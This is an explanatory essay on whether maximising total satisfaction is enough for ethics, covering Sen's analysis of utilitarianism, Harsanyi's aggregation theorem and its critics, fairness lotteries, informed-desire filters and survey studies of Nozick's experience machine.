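# Is maximising aggregate satisfaction enough for ethics, and what else is needed?

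## What it means to optimise only for aggregate satisfaction

Utilitarianism is a family of ethical theories whose adherents judge acts, laws and institutions only by the total well-being of everyone affected. Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, gave the theory its classic form in 1789, and economists still use versions of his calculation to compare policies. In the theory's simplest form, the only goal is to maximise the total satisfaction of everyone affected. A *satisfaction maximiser* is a person, institution or machine that pursues only this goal.

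Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a satisfaction maximiser could be ethical. Defenders argue that the total already includes everything that matters morally, because anything that matters makes somebody's life go better or worse. Critics reply that the total leaves something out, but they disagree about what. Part of the dispute arises because people mean different things by "satisfaction" and "ethical".

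### Where the objective came from

Bentham judged actions by whether they tended to increase or reduce the happiness of those concerned, and he defined happiness as enjoying pleasures and being free of pains. John Stuart Mill added in 1861 that the standard is the greatest total happiness, not the agent's own. Henry Sidgwick defined the quantity more exactly as the greatest attainable surplus of pleasure over pain. Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, collected these definitions to object that the economist Amartya Sen had traced the idea of utility as fulfilled desire back to Sidgwick, when none of the three men defined it that way. The objection is historically fair, but later utilitarians, including the philosopher R. M. Hare and the economist John Harsanyi, did replace pleasure with preferences, so the modern objective covers more than its founders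 had in mind.

### Three meanings of satisfaction

Broadly, a person's satisfaction is how well things go for them by their own standards. It can mean pleasant experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that Bentham measured an experience mainly by its duration and intensity. Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of basic animal pleasure. Satisfaction can also mean fulfilled preference, which requires the world to be as the person wants it, whether or not they feel anything when it is. Or it can mean a favourable judgement of one's life as a whole, which social scientists measure by asking people to rate their lives from 0 to 10.

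The different meanings of satisfaction usually favour the same choice, but *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (Plant, 2020) describes a case in which they conflict. An artist is poor, constantly rejected and miserable. He would feel much better as an accountant, yet he judges that his life goes better as a painter. A satisfaction maximiser should steer him towards accountancy if satisfaction means pleasant experience, but should let him keep painting if it means his own judgement of his life.

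A person's preferences can be fulfilled without changing either of the other two quantities. Suppose the artist badly wants a museum to hang one of his pictures, and a museum abroad does so without his ever hearing of it. He has got what he wanted, but his days are no more pleasant and his opinion of his life is unchanged. A maximiser of fulfilled preferences would count this as a gain for him, while a maximiser of either of the other quantities would not.

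Plant doubts that the judgement reading is separate. On his analysis, it picks out the same lives as one desire theory, which counts only a person's desires about how his or her life should go as a whole. The artist's wish to live as a painter is such a desire, but his wish about the museum may not be. If Plant is right, the deeper division is between feeling and wanting, and we must still choose which wants to count.

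Satisfaction itself also differs from what is convenient to measure. Plant reports that the 0-to-10 question takes about half a minute to answer, while the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and score each one, takes around 40 minutes. An institution might therefore believe that pleasant experience is what matters and still collect life ratings as a quicker proxy. Plant, who leans towards hedonism, thinks this is reasonable.

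### From persons to a total

Suppose that an option *x* would affect *n* people, and write *u*₁(*x*) for the satisfaction of the first person if the agent chooses *x*, *u*₂(*x*) for that of the second, and so on. The objective is then

W(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)

and a satisfaction maximiser picks the option with the largest W. Individual entries can be negative, since a life can go badly enough to be worse than nothing. When the agent is unsure what an option will lead to, the usual amendment is to multiply each possible total by its probability and add up the products.

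The slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" misdescribes this formula. If three people each gain 1 unit of satisfaction and a fourth loses 5, most people are better off but the total falls by 2, so a satisfaction maximiser would refuse the change.

The average is W divided by *n*. For a fixed group of people, the average and the total rank all options the same way, because every total is divided by the same number. The rankings can differ only when the choice affects how many people there will be, as a policy on contraception might.

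Adding up people's satisfaction requires a common unit. We can find out which of two things Jones prefers by letting her choose. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* points out, no such test shows whether her preference is stronger than Smith's. There are many proposals for making this comparison, but none has won general agreement. This is also a problem for anyone who wants to help the person who is worse off, since they have to know who that is.

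The question of whether maximising the sum is enough has content only if *u* describes something about people that we could in principle find out without first settling what is right. If we instead assign the numbers so that equal amounts of *u* always stand for equal moral importance, "maximise the sum" means no more than "do what matters most". Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, warned that this route to utilitarianism meets little resistance because it has so little content. Its defenders can meet any objection by changing the numbers. If a sick person's claim ought to come first, for example, they can give that person's gain a higher *u*.

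Even if satisfaction can be measured in a common unit, one may ask why it should be added up. Bentham told his readers to add but said little to defend doing so. The best-known attempt to justify adding is a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955, which derives the sum from assumptions about rational choice.

### Three claims inside one objective

Sen separated the utilitarian objective into three claims, each of which a person can accept or reject separately. *Consequentialism* is the claim that an act is right or wrong only because of the value of its outcome compared with the alternatives. *Welfarism* is the claim that how good an outcome is depends only on how well off individuals are in it. *Sum-ranking* is the claim that outcomes are ranked by total individual satisfaction, however it is distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the classic theory further, into eleven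 claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, but Sen's three are enough to identify the main disputes.

Suppose an employer must choose between two pay schemes for Ann and Ben, who do the same job. Scheme X would leave Ann with a satisfaction of 10 and Ben with 1, while scheme Y would leave Ann with 3 and Ben with 2. (The numbers are Sen's, and the workplace is added for illustration.) A satisfaction maximiser chooses X because its total is 11, compared with 5 for Y.

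Someone who denies sum-ranking can still hold that only the four numbers matter, but combine them differently. For example, they could judge each scheme by its worst-off person. Ben has 1 under X and the lowest figure under Y is 2, so Y is better by this rule. Economists often attribute the rule to the philosopher John Rawls, although he compared people's shares of goods such as income and liberty, not their satisfaction.

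Denying welfarism means using information that the four numbers do not contain. Suppose that 8 of Ann's 10 points under X come from her pleasure in seeing Ben earn less than she does. Rawls held that nobody has any claim to enjoyment of this kind. Without it, X is worth 3 and Y is better with 5. Sen observed that a critic of welfarism need only give such pleasures less weight than others of equal intensity. Y is then better if Ann's gloating counts for less than a quarter of its full value. A critic could also count the pleasures in full and say that Ben should have the same pay as Ann simply because he does the same work.

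Suppose instead that the employer has promised Ben scheme Y. Someone who rejects consequentialism may agree that X would be the better outcome, even counting Ben's disappointment, and still hold that the employer must keep the promise.

| Claim denied | What now matters | Choice | What would bring back X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The total | X, 11 against 5 | – |
| Sum-ranking | The level of the worst-off person | Y, 2 against 1 | A scheme X that left Ben above 2 |
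| Welfarism | Where Ann's pleasure comes from | Y, 5 against 3 | Ann's 8 points having an innocent source |
| Consequentialism | The promise to Ben | Y | Ben releasing the employer |

All three critics choose Y here, but only by coincidence. A change in the facts can satisfy one of them without changing the views of the other two.

Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams made a more general criticism in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). They treated a moral principle as a rule about which information to ignore, and examined what is lost at each step. Welfarism reduces everything about *n* people to *n* numbers. Sum-ranking then adds these numbers into one total, which removes any record of who has what. Taking an average doesn't restore any of the lost information. Consequentialism extends the loss from outcomes to acts, so someone can judge an act without knowing who is doing what to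 whom. Sen and Williams wrote that people count in this procedure much as individual petrol tanks count in a study of national petrol consumption.

A defender can answer that friendships, plans and promises do count in the total, because people suffer when they lose them. Sen and Williams accept that these things affect satisfaction, but dispute that this is the only way they matter. By contrast, the economist Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, defends both the welfarist claim and the summing.

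### Judging the choice and judging the chooser

A common objection to maximising aggregate satisfaction is that no agent can trace every effect of every option on every person for all time. Most utilitarians reply that this confuses a *criterion of rightness*, which is what makes an act right, with a *decision procedure*, which is how an agent should choose. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculation before every moral judgement, and Sidgwick wrote that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the end people consciously aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing. Total return makes an investment good, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund rather than trying to pick the winners.

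People who work out the consequences case by case make mistakes, take too long and tend to favour their own interests. If they would produce more satisfaction by routinely keeping promises, then by the same criterion they should do that instead of calculating. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate. He also sees a possible tension for act-consequentialists, who judge each act by its own consequences, because they would tell people to live by rules while denying that rules help make an act right.

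A satisfaction maximiser's objective does not settle how it behaves from day to day. One maximiser might calculate constantly, while another might follow a few firm rules, chosen because following them yields the largest total. An observer could find it hard to tell the second from an agent who cares about the rules for their own sake, at least until breaking a rule would plainly do more good.

"Ethical" has a similar ambiguity. It may mean that the system's choices are right, or that it chooses as a good agent would. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills him. Some utilitarians say that Alice acted wrongly because of what happened, but that she deserves no blame because her motive was good and she could not have foreseen the crash. Others avoid the verdict that she acted wrongly by judging acts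 on the consequences an agent could reasonably expect. Even on that view, a right act does not show that the agent is good. A man who pays for a hospital wing purely to humiliate a rival may be choosing the option with the best foreseeable consequences, but few people would call him a good man for it.

### Four forms of added criterion

Proposals for supplementing the total come in four main forms, and three of them match Sen's three claims.

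A *filter* removes or corrects some satisfactions before they are added up, for example by leaving out Ann's pleasure in Ben's lower pay. Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even though he was a utilitarian. Milder filters correct only for error, by replacing what a person wants with what they would want if well informed, or give less weight to wants that people have lowered to fit hard circumstances. Whether a filter amounts to denying welfarism depends on the reason for it. If a thirsty man wants to drink from a glass that he doesn't know is full of acid, correcting his wish seems to be a better way of measuring his own good. Excluding a sadist's pleasure does conflict with welfarism, because it means that some of what is good for a person should not count.

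A *priority weight* makes a gain count for more when the person who receives it is worse off. It changes only sum-ranking, and how much it changes depends on how steep the weight is. If the employer adds the square roots of the satisfaction levels, X still wins, by about 4.2 to 3.1. If the employer uses a much steeper weight and scores each person at −1 divided by their satisfaction level, X totals −1.1 and Y about −0.83, so Y wins. Two people who agree that the worse off deserve priority can therefore still disagree about actual cases.

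A *constraint* rules out an option regardless of how much total satisfaction it would produce. For an employer who treats promises as binding, the promise to Ben rules out X, however high its total. A constraint may have a threshold, in which case it no longer applies when breaking it would prevent enough harm.

The remaining form is a *trait of character*, such as honesty or compassion, which is a settled disposition to notice certain things and act on them. It has no counterpart among Sen's claims, because they concern what makes outcomes good and acts right, while a trait belongs to the agent who chooses. Giving the employer such a trait would not determine which pay scheme is better, but it would affect whether the employer saw Ben's position as a reason at all.

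Any of the four can be part of the criterion or only part of the procedure. An employer may refuse to break promises because promise-breaking is wrong in itself, or because employers who allow themselves exceptions misjudge them and do more harm than good. Only the employer with the first reason rejects the view that total satisfaction is all that matters.

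## The case that one objective is enough

Bentham, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took it for granted that satisfaction should be added up, but economists became suspicious of the idea. Harsanyi began *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by admitting that the idea of social welfare as a sum of comparable utilities had not survived criticism from Vilfredo Pareto's followers. The economist Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with any mathematical function that suited one's own ethical judgements.

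Harsanyi answered that the choice of function is much less free than that. Anyone who accepts a few modest-looking conditions on how to rank risky options is committed to using a sum. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) rank this among the most important contributions to ethics of the twentieth century, and suspect that philosophers have neglected it because of the mathematics. The argument requires little more than the rules of probability, and it starts with a single person.

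### How gambles put numbers on a life

Ann would be best off as a teacher, worst off as a clerk, and in between as a gardener. We can't tell from this order whether gardening is nearly as good for her as teaching or only slightly better than clerking. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to find out by bringing in risk.

We can give teaching the number 1 and clerking the number 0, then find the gamble between them that is exactly as good for Ann as gardening for certain. If it is an 80% chance of teaching and a 20% chance of clerking, gardening gets 0.8. Ann needs very good odds of teaching to make up for losing gardening, so gardening must be nearly as good for her as teaching. If a 10% chance of teaching were enough, gardening would get 0.1. These numbers are called *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*, or VNM utilities.

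With these utilities, the utility of a gamble is the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose baking is worth 0.4 to Ann, and a coin toss will make her either a gardener or a baker. We can replace gardening with the gamble that is equally good for her, an 80% chance of teaching, and baking with a 40% chance of teaching. Her overall chance of teaching is then half of 80% plus half of 40%, or 60%, so the coin toss is worth 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4.

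The method works if the ranking of gambles obeys *expected utility theory*, which rests on four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, at least one is as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: when A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: a better gamble stays better when we mix an equal chance of something else into it and into its rival.
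- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If teaching is as good for Ann as an even chance of flying planes or clerking, then flying gets 2. The ratios between differences stay the same on every version of the scale, so gardening is always four times as far from clerking as it is from teaching.

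### From two people to a sum

Harsanyi's *aggregation theorem* concerns a fixed group of people and has three premises. First, for each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory. Second, the ranking of gambles by how good they are overall also obeys it. Third, if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Philosophers call the third premise *ex ante Pareto* because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows how the gambles will turn out.

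Harsanyi wrote about what people prefer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write about what is better for them, which leaves all three meanings of satisfaction open.

To see why a sum follows, suppose there is also Ben, whose middling job is worth 0.4 on his own scale from worst job to best. On the overall scale, let 1 stand for both people having their best jobs and 0 for both having their worst. Suppose the outcome is worth 0.6 if Ann has her best job and Ben has his worst, and 0.4 if Ben has his best and Ann has her worst. Let *x* be the overall value of both having their middling jobs. We can find *x* by comparing two coin tosses.

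| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Linked toss | Both get their middling jobs | Both get their worst jobs |
| Split toss | Ann gets her middling job, Ben his worst | Ben gets his middling job, Ann her worst |

Under either toss, Ann and Ben each have a 50% chance of their middling job and a 50% chance of their worst. Neither toss is better for anyone, so by the Pareto premise the two are equally good overall.

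The linked toss is worth half of *x*, because tails is worth 0. If the split toss lands heads, Ben has his worst job, and Ann has a job that is exactly as good for her as an 80% chance of her best. Pareto lets us exchange the job for the chance, since nothing changes for Ben. Heads is therefore worth 80% of 0.6, which is 0.48. By the same reasoning, tails is worth 40% of 0.4, or 0.16. The split toss is worth half of 0.48 plus half of 0.16, and since it is exactly as good as the linked toss,

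*x* = 0.48 + 0.16 = (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.64

This is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Ben's. If we rescale Ann's utility to run from 0 to 0.6 and Ben's from 0 to 0.4, the new scales already include the weights, so we can simply add the two utilities. The same steps work for any number of people.

The theorem is powerful because it shows what people must accept if they reject the sum. Suppose we can give Ann and Ben 5 units each for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. Someone who ranks outcomes by the worst-off person will refuse the toss, because it is sure to leave somebody with nothing. But the toss gives each of them an expected 5.5 units, so it is the better prospect for both. A defender of the sum can ask who benefits from refusing it.

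An egalitarian can reply that we know someone will lose, even if we don't know who. If we knew how the coin would land, we would prefer 5 each to 11 and 0, whichever person got the 0. Since we would prefer 5 each in either case, not knowing who will lose shouldn't change that preference. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject Pareto for gambles. She also reports an objection that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their mistaken beliefs about the odds. That objection is weaker if the premise concerns what is good for people rather than what they would choose.

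The premises attract people who want to base ethical decisions only on the needs and wants of others, not on their own tastes or self-image. The essay *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* describes this motive and points out an uncomfortable consequence. Many donors place a high value on giving one person a bed net against malaria, but not a million times that value on giving nets to a million people. Adding up benefits requires them to do so if the people benefit equally. A large enough group could then outweigh every other consideration, though Nebel objects that this needs an assumption Harsanyi did not make, such as that utilities have no upper limit.

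### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953, about an observer who must choose between societies without knowing who she will be in them, and who has an equal chance of being each person. He assumed that her choices obey expected utility theory, and that when she compares gambles in which she would certainly be Ben, she prefers whichever is better for Ben, and likewise for everyone else. Harsanyi showed that she ranks societies by a sum of individual utilities. Because she cannot favour herself, he took her ranking to be the moral one.

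Of the two pay schemes in the previous section, X leaves Ann with 10 and Ben with 1, while Y leaves Ann with 3 and Ben with 2. The observer has an even chance of being Ann or Ben. Her average is 5.5 under X and 2.5 under Y, so she chooses X.

Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, but he argued that they would follow the *maximin* rule and choose the society whose worst position is best. Applied to satisfaction, maximin is the worst-off rule from the previous section, and it selects Y. Both thought experiments exclude self-interest in the same way, but Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about how a sensible person chooses when she does not know her place.

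Maximin breaks the continuity axiom. If Ann followed it, she would never give up gardening for a chance to teach if there were any risk, even one in a billion, of ending up as a clerk. Few people live like this. Anyone who crosses a road to buy a newspaper accepts a small risk of disaster for a small gain. A follower of Rawls can answer that crossing a road is a poor model for a single choice that settles one's whole life.

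A more basic difficulty applies even if Harsanyi is right about gambling. Greaves notes that one might deny that what is good overall is what an ignorant but self-interested chooser would want. The observer who picks X takes a risk with her own prospects, while a real employer who picks X imposes a certain loss on Ben.

The aggregation theorem does not need this imaginary observer. Harsanyi thought we learn less about the nature of morality from the theorem than from the observer argument, but he called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial" (Mongin 1994, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*).

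### Whether the numbers measure well-being

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the VNM utilities added up in Harsanyi's theorem may not be the same quantity as the satisfaction a satisfaction maximiser adds up. VNM utilities represent how a person ranks gambles, and we don't have to treat them as a measure of how well that person's life goes.

The pay schemes show why this matters. Suppose that 10, 1, 3 and 2 are levels of well-being, and that Ann and Ben are both so cautious that their VNM utility is −1 divided by their well-being. By Harsanyi's theorem, Y is then better than X, although X has more total well-being. The steep priority weight in the previous section had the same effect. Greaves accepts that if well-being has its own definite scale and VNM utility does not match it, Harsanyi has proved utilitarianism false.

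Harsanyi never quite engaged with Sen's objection. He replied that Sen would have us judge policies by people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities while refusing to call them a measure of welfare, which he described as camouflage. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was, in a way, right to do so.

Greaves's argument concerns what "well-being" meant before decision theory. Suppose someone with a cubic crate asks, "If my crate is twice as big as yours, do I need a door twice as wide?" They do if "twice as big" means twice the length of a side. If it means twice the area of a face, a door about 1.4 times as wide is enough, and if it means twice the volume, about 1.26 times. Ordinary usage settles which of two crates is bigger, but not which of these readings is correct. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was similar. People could say which lives were better, but their usage did not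 fully settle how much better. Harsanyi was then free to make the word more precise, much as physicists after Einstein could decide that "mass" would mean rest mass. Given his more precise meaning, his theorem shows that the utilitarian claim is true if the theorem's premises are true.

She also considers setting the scale by counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or by measuring whatever in the brain turns out to produce happiness. But the number of levels might have little to do with how much the difference between the states matters, whereas VNM utility comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking. She calls her conclusion tentative.

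If Greaves is right, Harsanyi did not confuse two quantities. A critic can still define amounts of well-being in another way, and on that definition the total may be the wrong thing to maximise. Ordinary speech also provides some evidence for a scale that is independent of gambles. We say that one person is more cautious than another about her own well-being, which makes little sense if the gambles she accepts define its amounts.

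Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer Sen by granting him the independent scale. Suppose that on this scale an even gamble would give Ann either 1 unit or 9, while a safe option would give her 4.5. Ann is cautious, so the safe option is better for her, and nobody else is affected. A utilitarian who adds up expected satisfaction must choose the gamble, because its expected satisfaction is 5 units rather than 4.5, and this makes Ann's prospects worse without benefiting anyone. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove more generally that if a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that are certain can be extended to gambles without violating expected utility theory or the Pareto principle, the satisfactions in the sum must already be VNM utilities.

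Greaves criticised the argument when it was still a manuscript, because it assumes the independent scale that she doubts exists. The two replies are stronger together. If there is no independent scale, Harsanyi may choose one. If there is, a utilitarian who uses any scale other than VNM utility will sometimes have to overrule people's preferences about risks that affect only themselves. Sen could accept this and conclude that utilitarianism is false, but he would then be rejecting it because it conflicts with Harsanyi's premises.

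### A common unit and equal weights

The proof gives no reason to count Ann's best job for 0.6 and Ben's for 0.4, since weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would satisfy the premises equally well. Changing the scales, as above, can hide the weights but does not make them equal. The theorem therefore supports *weighted* utilitarianism, while Bentham gave everybody a weight of 1. Greaves accepts this criticism.

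Sen had asked for weights that do not depend on the particular utilities being added. Mongin met this demand by considering every possible combination of individual utility functions, not just one group with fixed tastes. He also required that the ranking of two options depend only on how well people do under those two. The same weights must then apply to every combination. Equal weights require a further symmetry condition, that the ranking stays the same if Ann and Ben exchange utility functions. This condition is natural only if a unit on Ann's scale represents as much as a unit on Ben's.

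VNM utilities alone don't let us compare one person's satisfaction with another's, because we find each person's scale separately. The impartial observer has an equal chance of being each person, which prevents her from favouring anyone, but she still has to judge how being Ann with her best job compares with being Ben with his. Harsanyi's premises don't specify how she should make that judgement.

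Broome suggested that the overall ranking sets the unit for measuring people's good so that, as Nebel quotes him, the total equals the general good. This guarantees that the general good is the sum of people's good, but Sen warned in *Equality of What?* that we cannot use a total that is correct by definition to decide what to do. Nebel rejects Broome's view and prefers to look for an independent way of comparing people.

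Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends a way of comparing happiness between people that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. The unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, and it counts the same for everyone. This gives the comparison a basis in fact, but two barely noticeable improvements might not matter equally.

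A rough comparison of people's satisfaction is often enough to tell which option has the larger total. Greaves points out that everybody thinks a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. In the pay schemes, Ann gains 7 units if the employer chooses X instead of Y, and Ben loses 1. X has the larger total unless one of Ben's units is worth more than seven of Ann's, so the employer needs only a rough idea of how their units compare. When gains and losses are close, there may be no definite answer about which total is larger.

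### One prize and two people

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked a different premise, that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. Suppose Ann and Ben need a medicine equally and there is only one dose. We could give it to Ann or toss a coin. Most people think the toss is fairer, because it gives Ben a chance.

If the dose is worth 1 to whoever gets it, total satisfaction is 1 whether we give it to Ann or toss a coin between her and Ben. The independence axiom implies that the two options are equally good, because it is equally good overall whether Ann or Ben gets the dose, and giving each of them a half-chance cannot change that.

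A satisfaction maximiser who is indifferent may still toss the coin. But if the dose is worth 1.01 to Ann and 1 to Ben, the maximiser must give it to Ann. If this happens every week, Ben never gets a chance.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, dropped independence and required a preference for the toss. They kept the Pareto premise and required symmetry between mirror-image gambles, so that a one-third chance for Ann and two-thirds for Ben is as good as the reverse. The overall ranking must then follow a formula that includes squares or products of people's expected utilities. A simple example is *a* + *b* + *ab*, where *a* and *b* are Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. Naming Ann scores 1, an even toss scores 1.25, and a gamble of one-third to two-thirds scores about 1.22. The even toss still scores higher than naming Ann when the dose is worth slightly more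 to her.

A defender of maximising aggregate satisfaction can reply that people care about how others treat them. If Ben would resent our simply picking Ann, his resentment would lower the total, so a maximiser has a reason to toss the coin. But this explains the value of fairness only where somebody's satisfaction depends on it. Even if Ben never learned how the decision was made, many people would think he should have had a chance.

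Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a taste for artificial lotteries leads to very odd policies. The formula above illustrates one problem. Suppose the coin falls in Ann's favour and we apply the formula again before handing over the dose. A fresh toss scores 1.25 and giving Ann the dose scores 1, so we should toss again, and keep tossing endlessly. To stop, we have to take into account that Ben has already had his chance. This seems reasonable, but it means that the best choice depends on what has already happened as well as on what could happen next. Diamond's example shows that the independence axiom excludes a kind of fairness that many people value, but, as Harsanyi's reply shows, allowing for that fairness is not simple.

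### People who cannot decide

The completeness axiom is also open to doubt. The artist in the previous section might be unable to say whether life as a painter would be better, worse or equally good for him compared with life as an accountant.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) gives each person a set of utility functions instead of one. A person ranks one gamble at least as high as another only if every function in the set agrees, and otherwise reserves judgement. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had already shown that, under the usual Pareto premise, each utility function the social planner uses must be a weighted sum of functions from the individuals' sets. The planner could still ignore most combinations of those functions. Kurata and Nakamura add the premise that if nobody thinks A is at least as good as B, the planner may not think so either. Then,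 if there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, every combination of individual functions must appear in some weighted sum that the planner uses.

So without completeness we can still add satisfaction across people, but we may not get a single total. Suppose Ann's gain from a policy is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, Ben's loss is 0.7, and we give them equal weight. The total changes by anything from −0.1 to +0.1, so the planner has to reserve judgement. A satisfaction maximiser would need some other way to choose. The result also doesn't specify the weights, and it allows some of them to be zero.

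### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about how to rank outcomes and gambles, and Greaves treats what one ought to do as a separate part of utilitarianism. An employer can therefore accept every premise and still think that her promise to Ben rules out X. Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian and did not think that each act should aim at the largest sum.

The theorem also assumes that we already know whose satisfaction counts. We cannot use it to decide whether to include animals or, because the group is fixed, whether adding happy people makes the world better. The problem can arise even with one person. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* describes a five-year-old who could stay in one country or move to another. Either way, the adult the child becomes may find the alternative unacceptable, so there may be no single answer to what is best for the child.

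The Pareto premise also assumes welfarism. As Epstein and Segal point out, even its weakest form, that options equally good for everyone are equally good overall, excludes all information except how individuals fare. If two arrangements are equally good for Ben, but in one of them Ann secretly enjoys his failures, her enjoyment makes that arrangement better for her and worse for nobody, so by the Pareto premise it is better overall. Harsanyi did not accept this conclusion. He excluded malicious preferences before adding, and so did not apply his own premise to everything that makes a person's life go better by that person's own standards.

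## Correcting what counts as satisfaction

Like Harsanyi, many utilitarians think we should add up everyone's satisfaction, but that some of it should not count as it stands. People take pleasure in things that are not true, settle for very little because they have never had more, enjoy other people's failures, and want things only because a seller has taught them to. Philosophers have proposed a filter for each of these faults.

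The mildest correction excludes preferences that rest on mistakes. Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their choices from their "true" preferences, which are those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a fit state to choose. He counted only true preferences towards aggregate satisfaction. This *informed-desire test* excludes a thirsty man's wish to drink acid that he mistakes for water.

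The test needs careful wording, because learning facts can also change what a person wants. If Ben could vividly picture what was going on in his friends' stomachs, he might stop wanting to have dinner with them, but that doesn't make the dinners bad for him now. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested asking what a person's informed self would want for their actual self. An informed Ben can still want the actual Ben to enjoy his dinners.

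### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose their experiences for the next two, though in a 1989 version they enter for life. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others.

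If satisfaction means pleasant experience, a satisfaction maximiser should want everyone to enter the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* adds that a utilitarian who cared only about pleasure should not go in first, because she would do more good by staying out and persuading two other people to enter.

Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them, and to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. He also thought we want contact with a world that people did not make. He considered adding a machine that would first make us brave and kind, and another that would produce the results we would have produced in the world. He still found these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

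In his later example, which needs no technology, a man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, but his friends and critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. He never finds out. His life feels wonderful to him, yet few of us would wish it on our own children. One possible filter counts a pleasure for less when what a person is pleased about is false, as when this man takes pleasure in being loved. The philosopher Fred Feldman has described a version of hedonism with this adjustment.

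### Asking people about the machine

For decades philosophers thought that people's refusal to plug into Nozick's experience machine nearly refuted hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, later gave the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction.

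Another possible explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates it with a study in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10% accepted a free offer to swap, although roughly half would be expected to prefer the other gift.

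Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student, tested for this bias by reversing the scenario. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine, then asked whether they would want to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when he told them nothing about their real lives, 13% when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and only 50% when he said they were really multi-millionaire artists in Monaco.

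The Monaco result is the surprising one, because half of those students turned down both reality and riches. De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is real. However, he had only about 24 students for each scenario. Leaving the machine also meant losing everyone they knew, and the philosopher Basil Smith argued that it is rational to hold on to the people one loves.

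Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the choice. In his scenario, a stranger, Boris, discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one life for good. About 55% of students said he should choose the machine, roughly 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's scenario. In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) attributed about 12 points of this gap to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing irrelevant details. Status quo bias may therefore be only part of why people refuse the machine.

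Boris's life in the machine is also much more enjoyable than his real one. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that people could believe reality matters and still think a large gain in pleasure matters more. This would explain why De Brigard's students were so much keener to avoid prison than Monaco. Cosker-Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people online which one Boris should choose, and 73 said reality.

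The survey offered no option for "equally good", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a severe flaw. Cosker-Rowland's answer was that people who saw no difference would have split about evenly, and that only one of the 73 said in their written explanation that it made no difference. This is good evidence that people preferred reality, but it doesn't show how strongly. Boris lost nothing by living in reality in this version, so even someone who was almost sure that only pleasure matters might choose it in case reality matters too.

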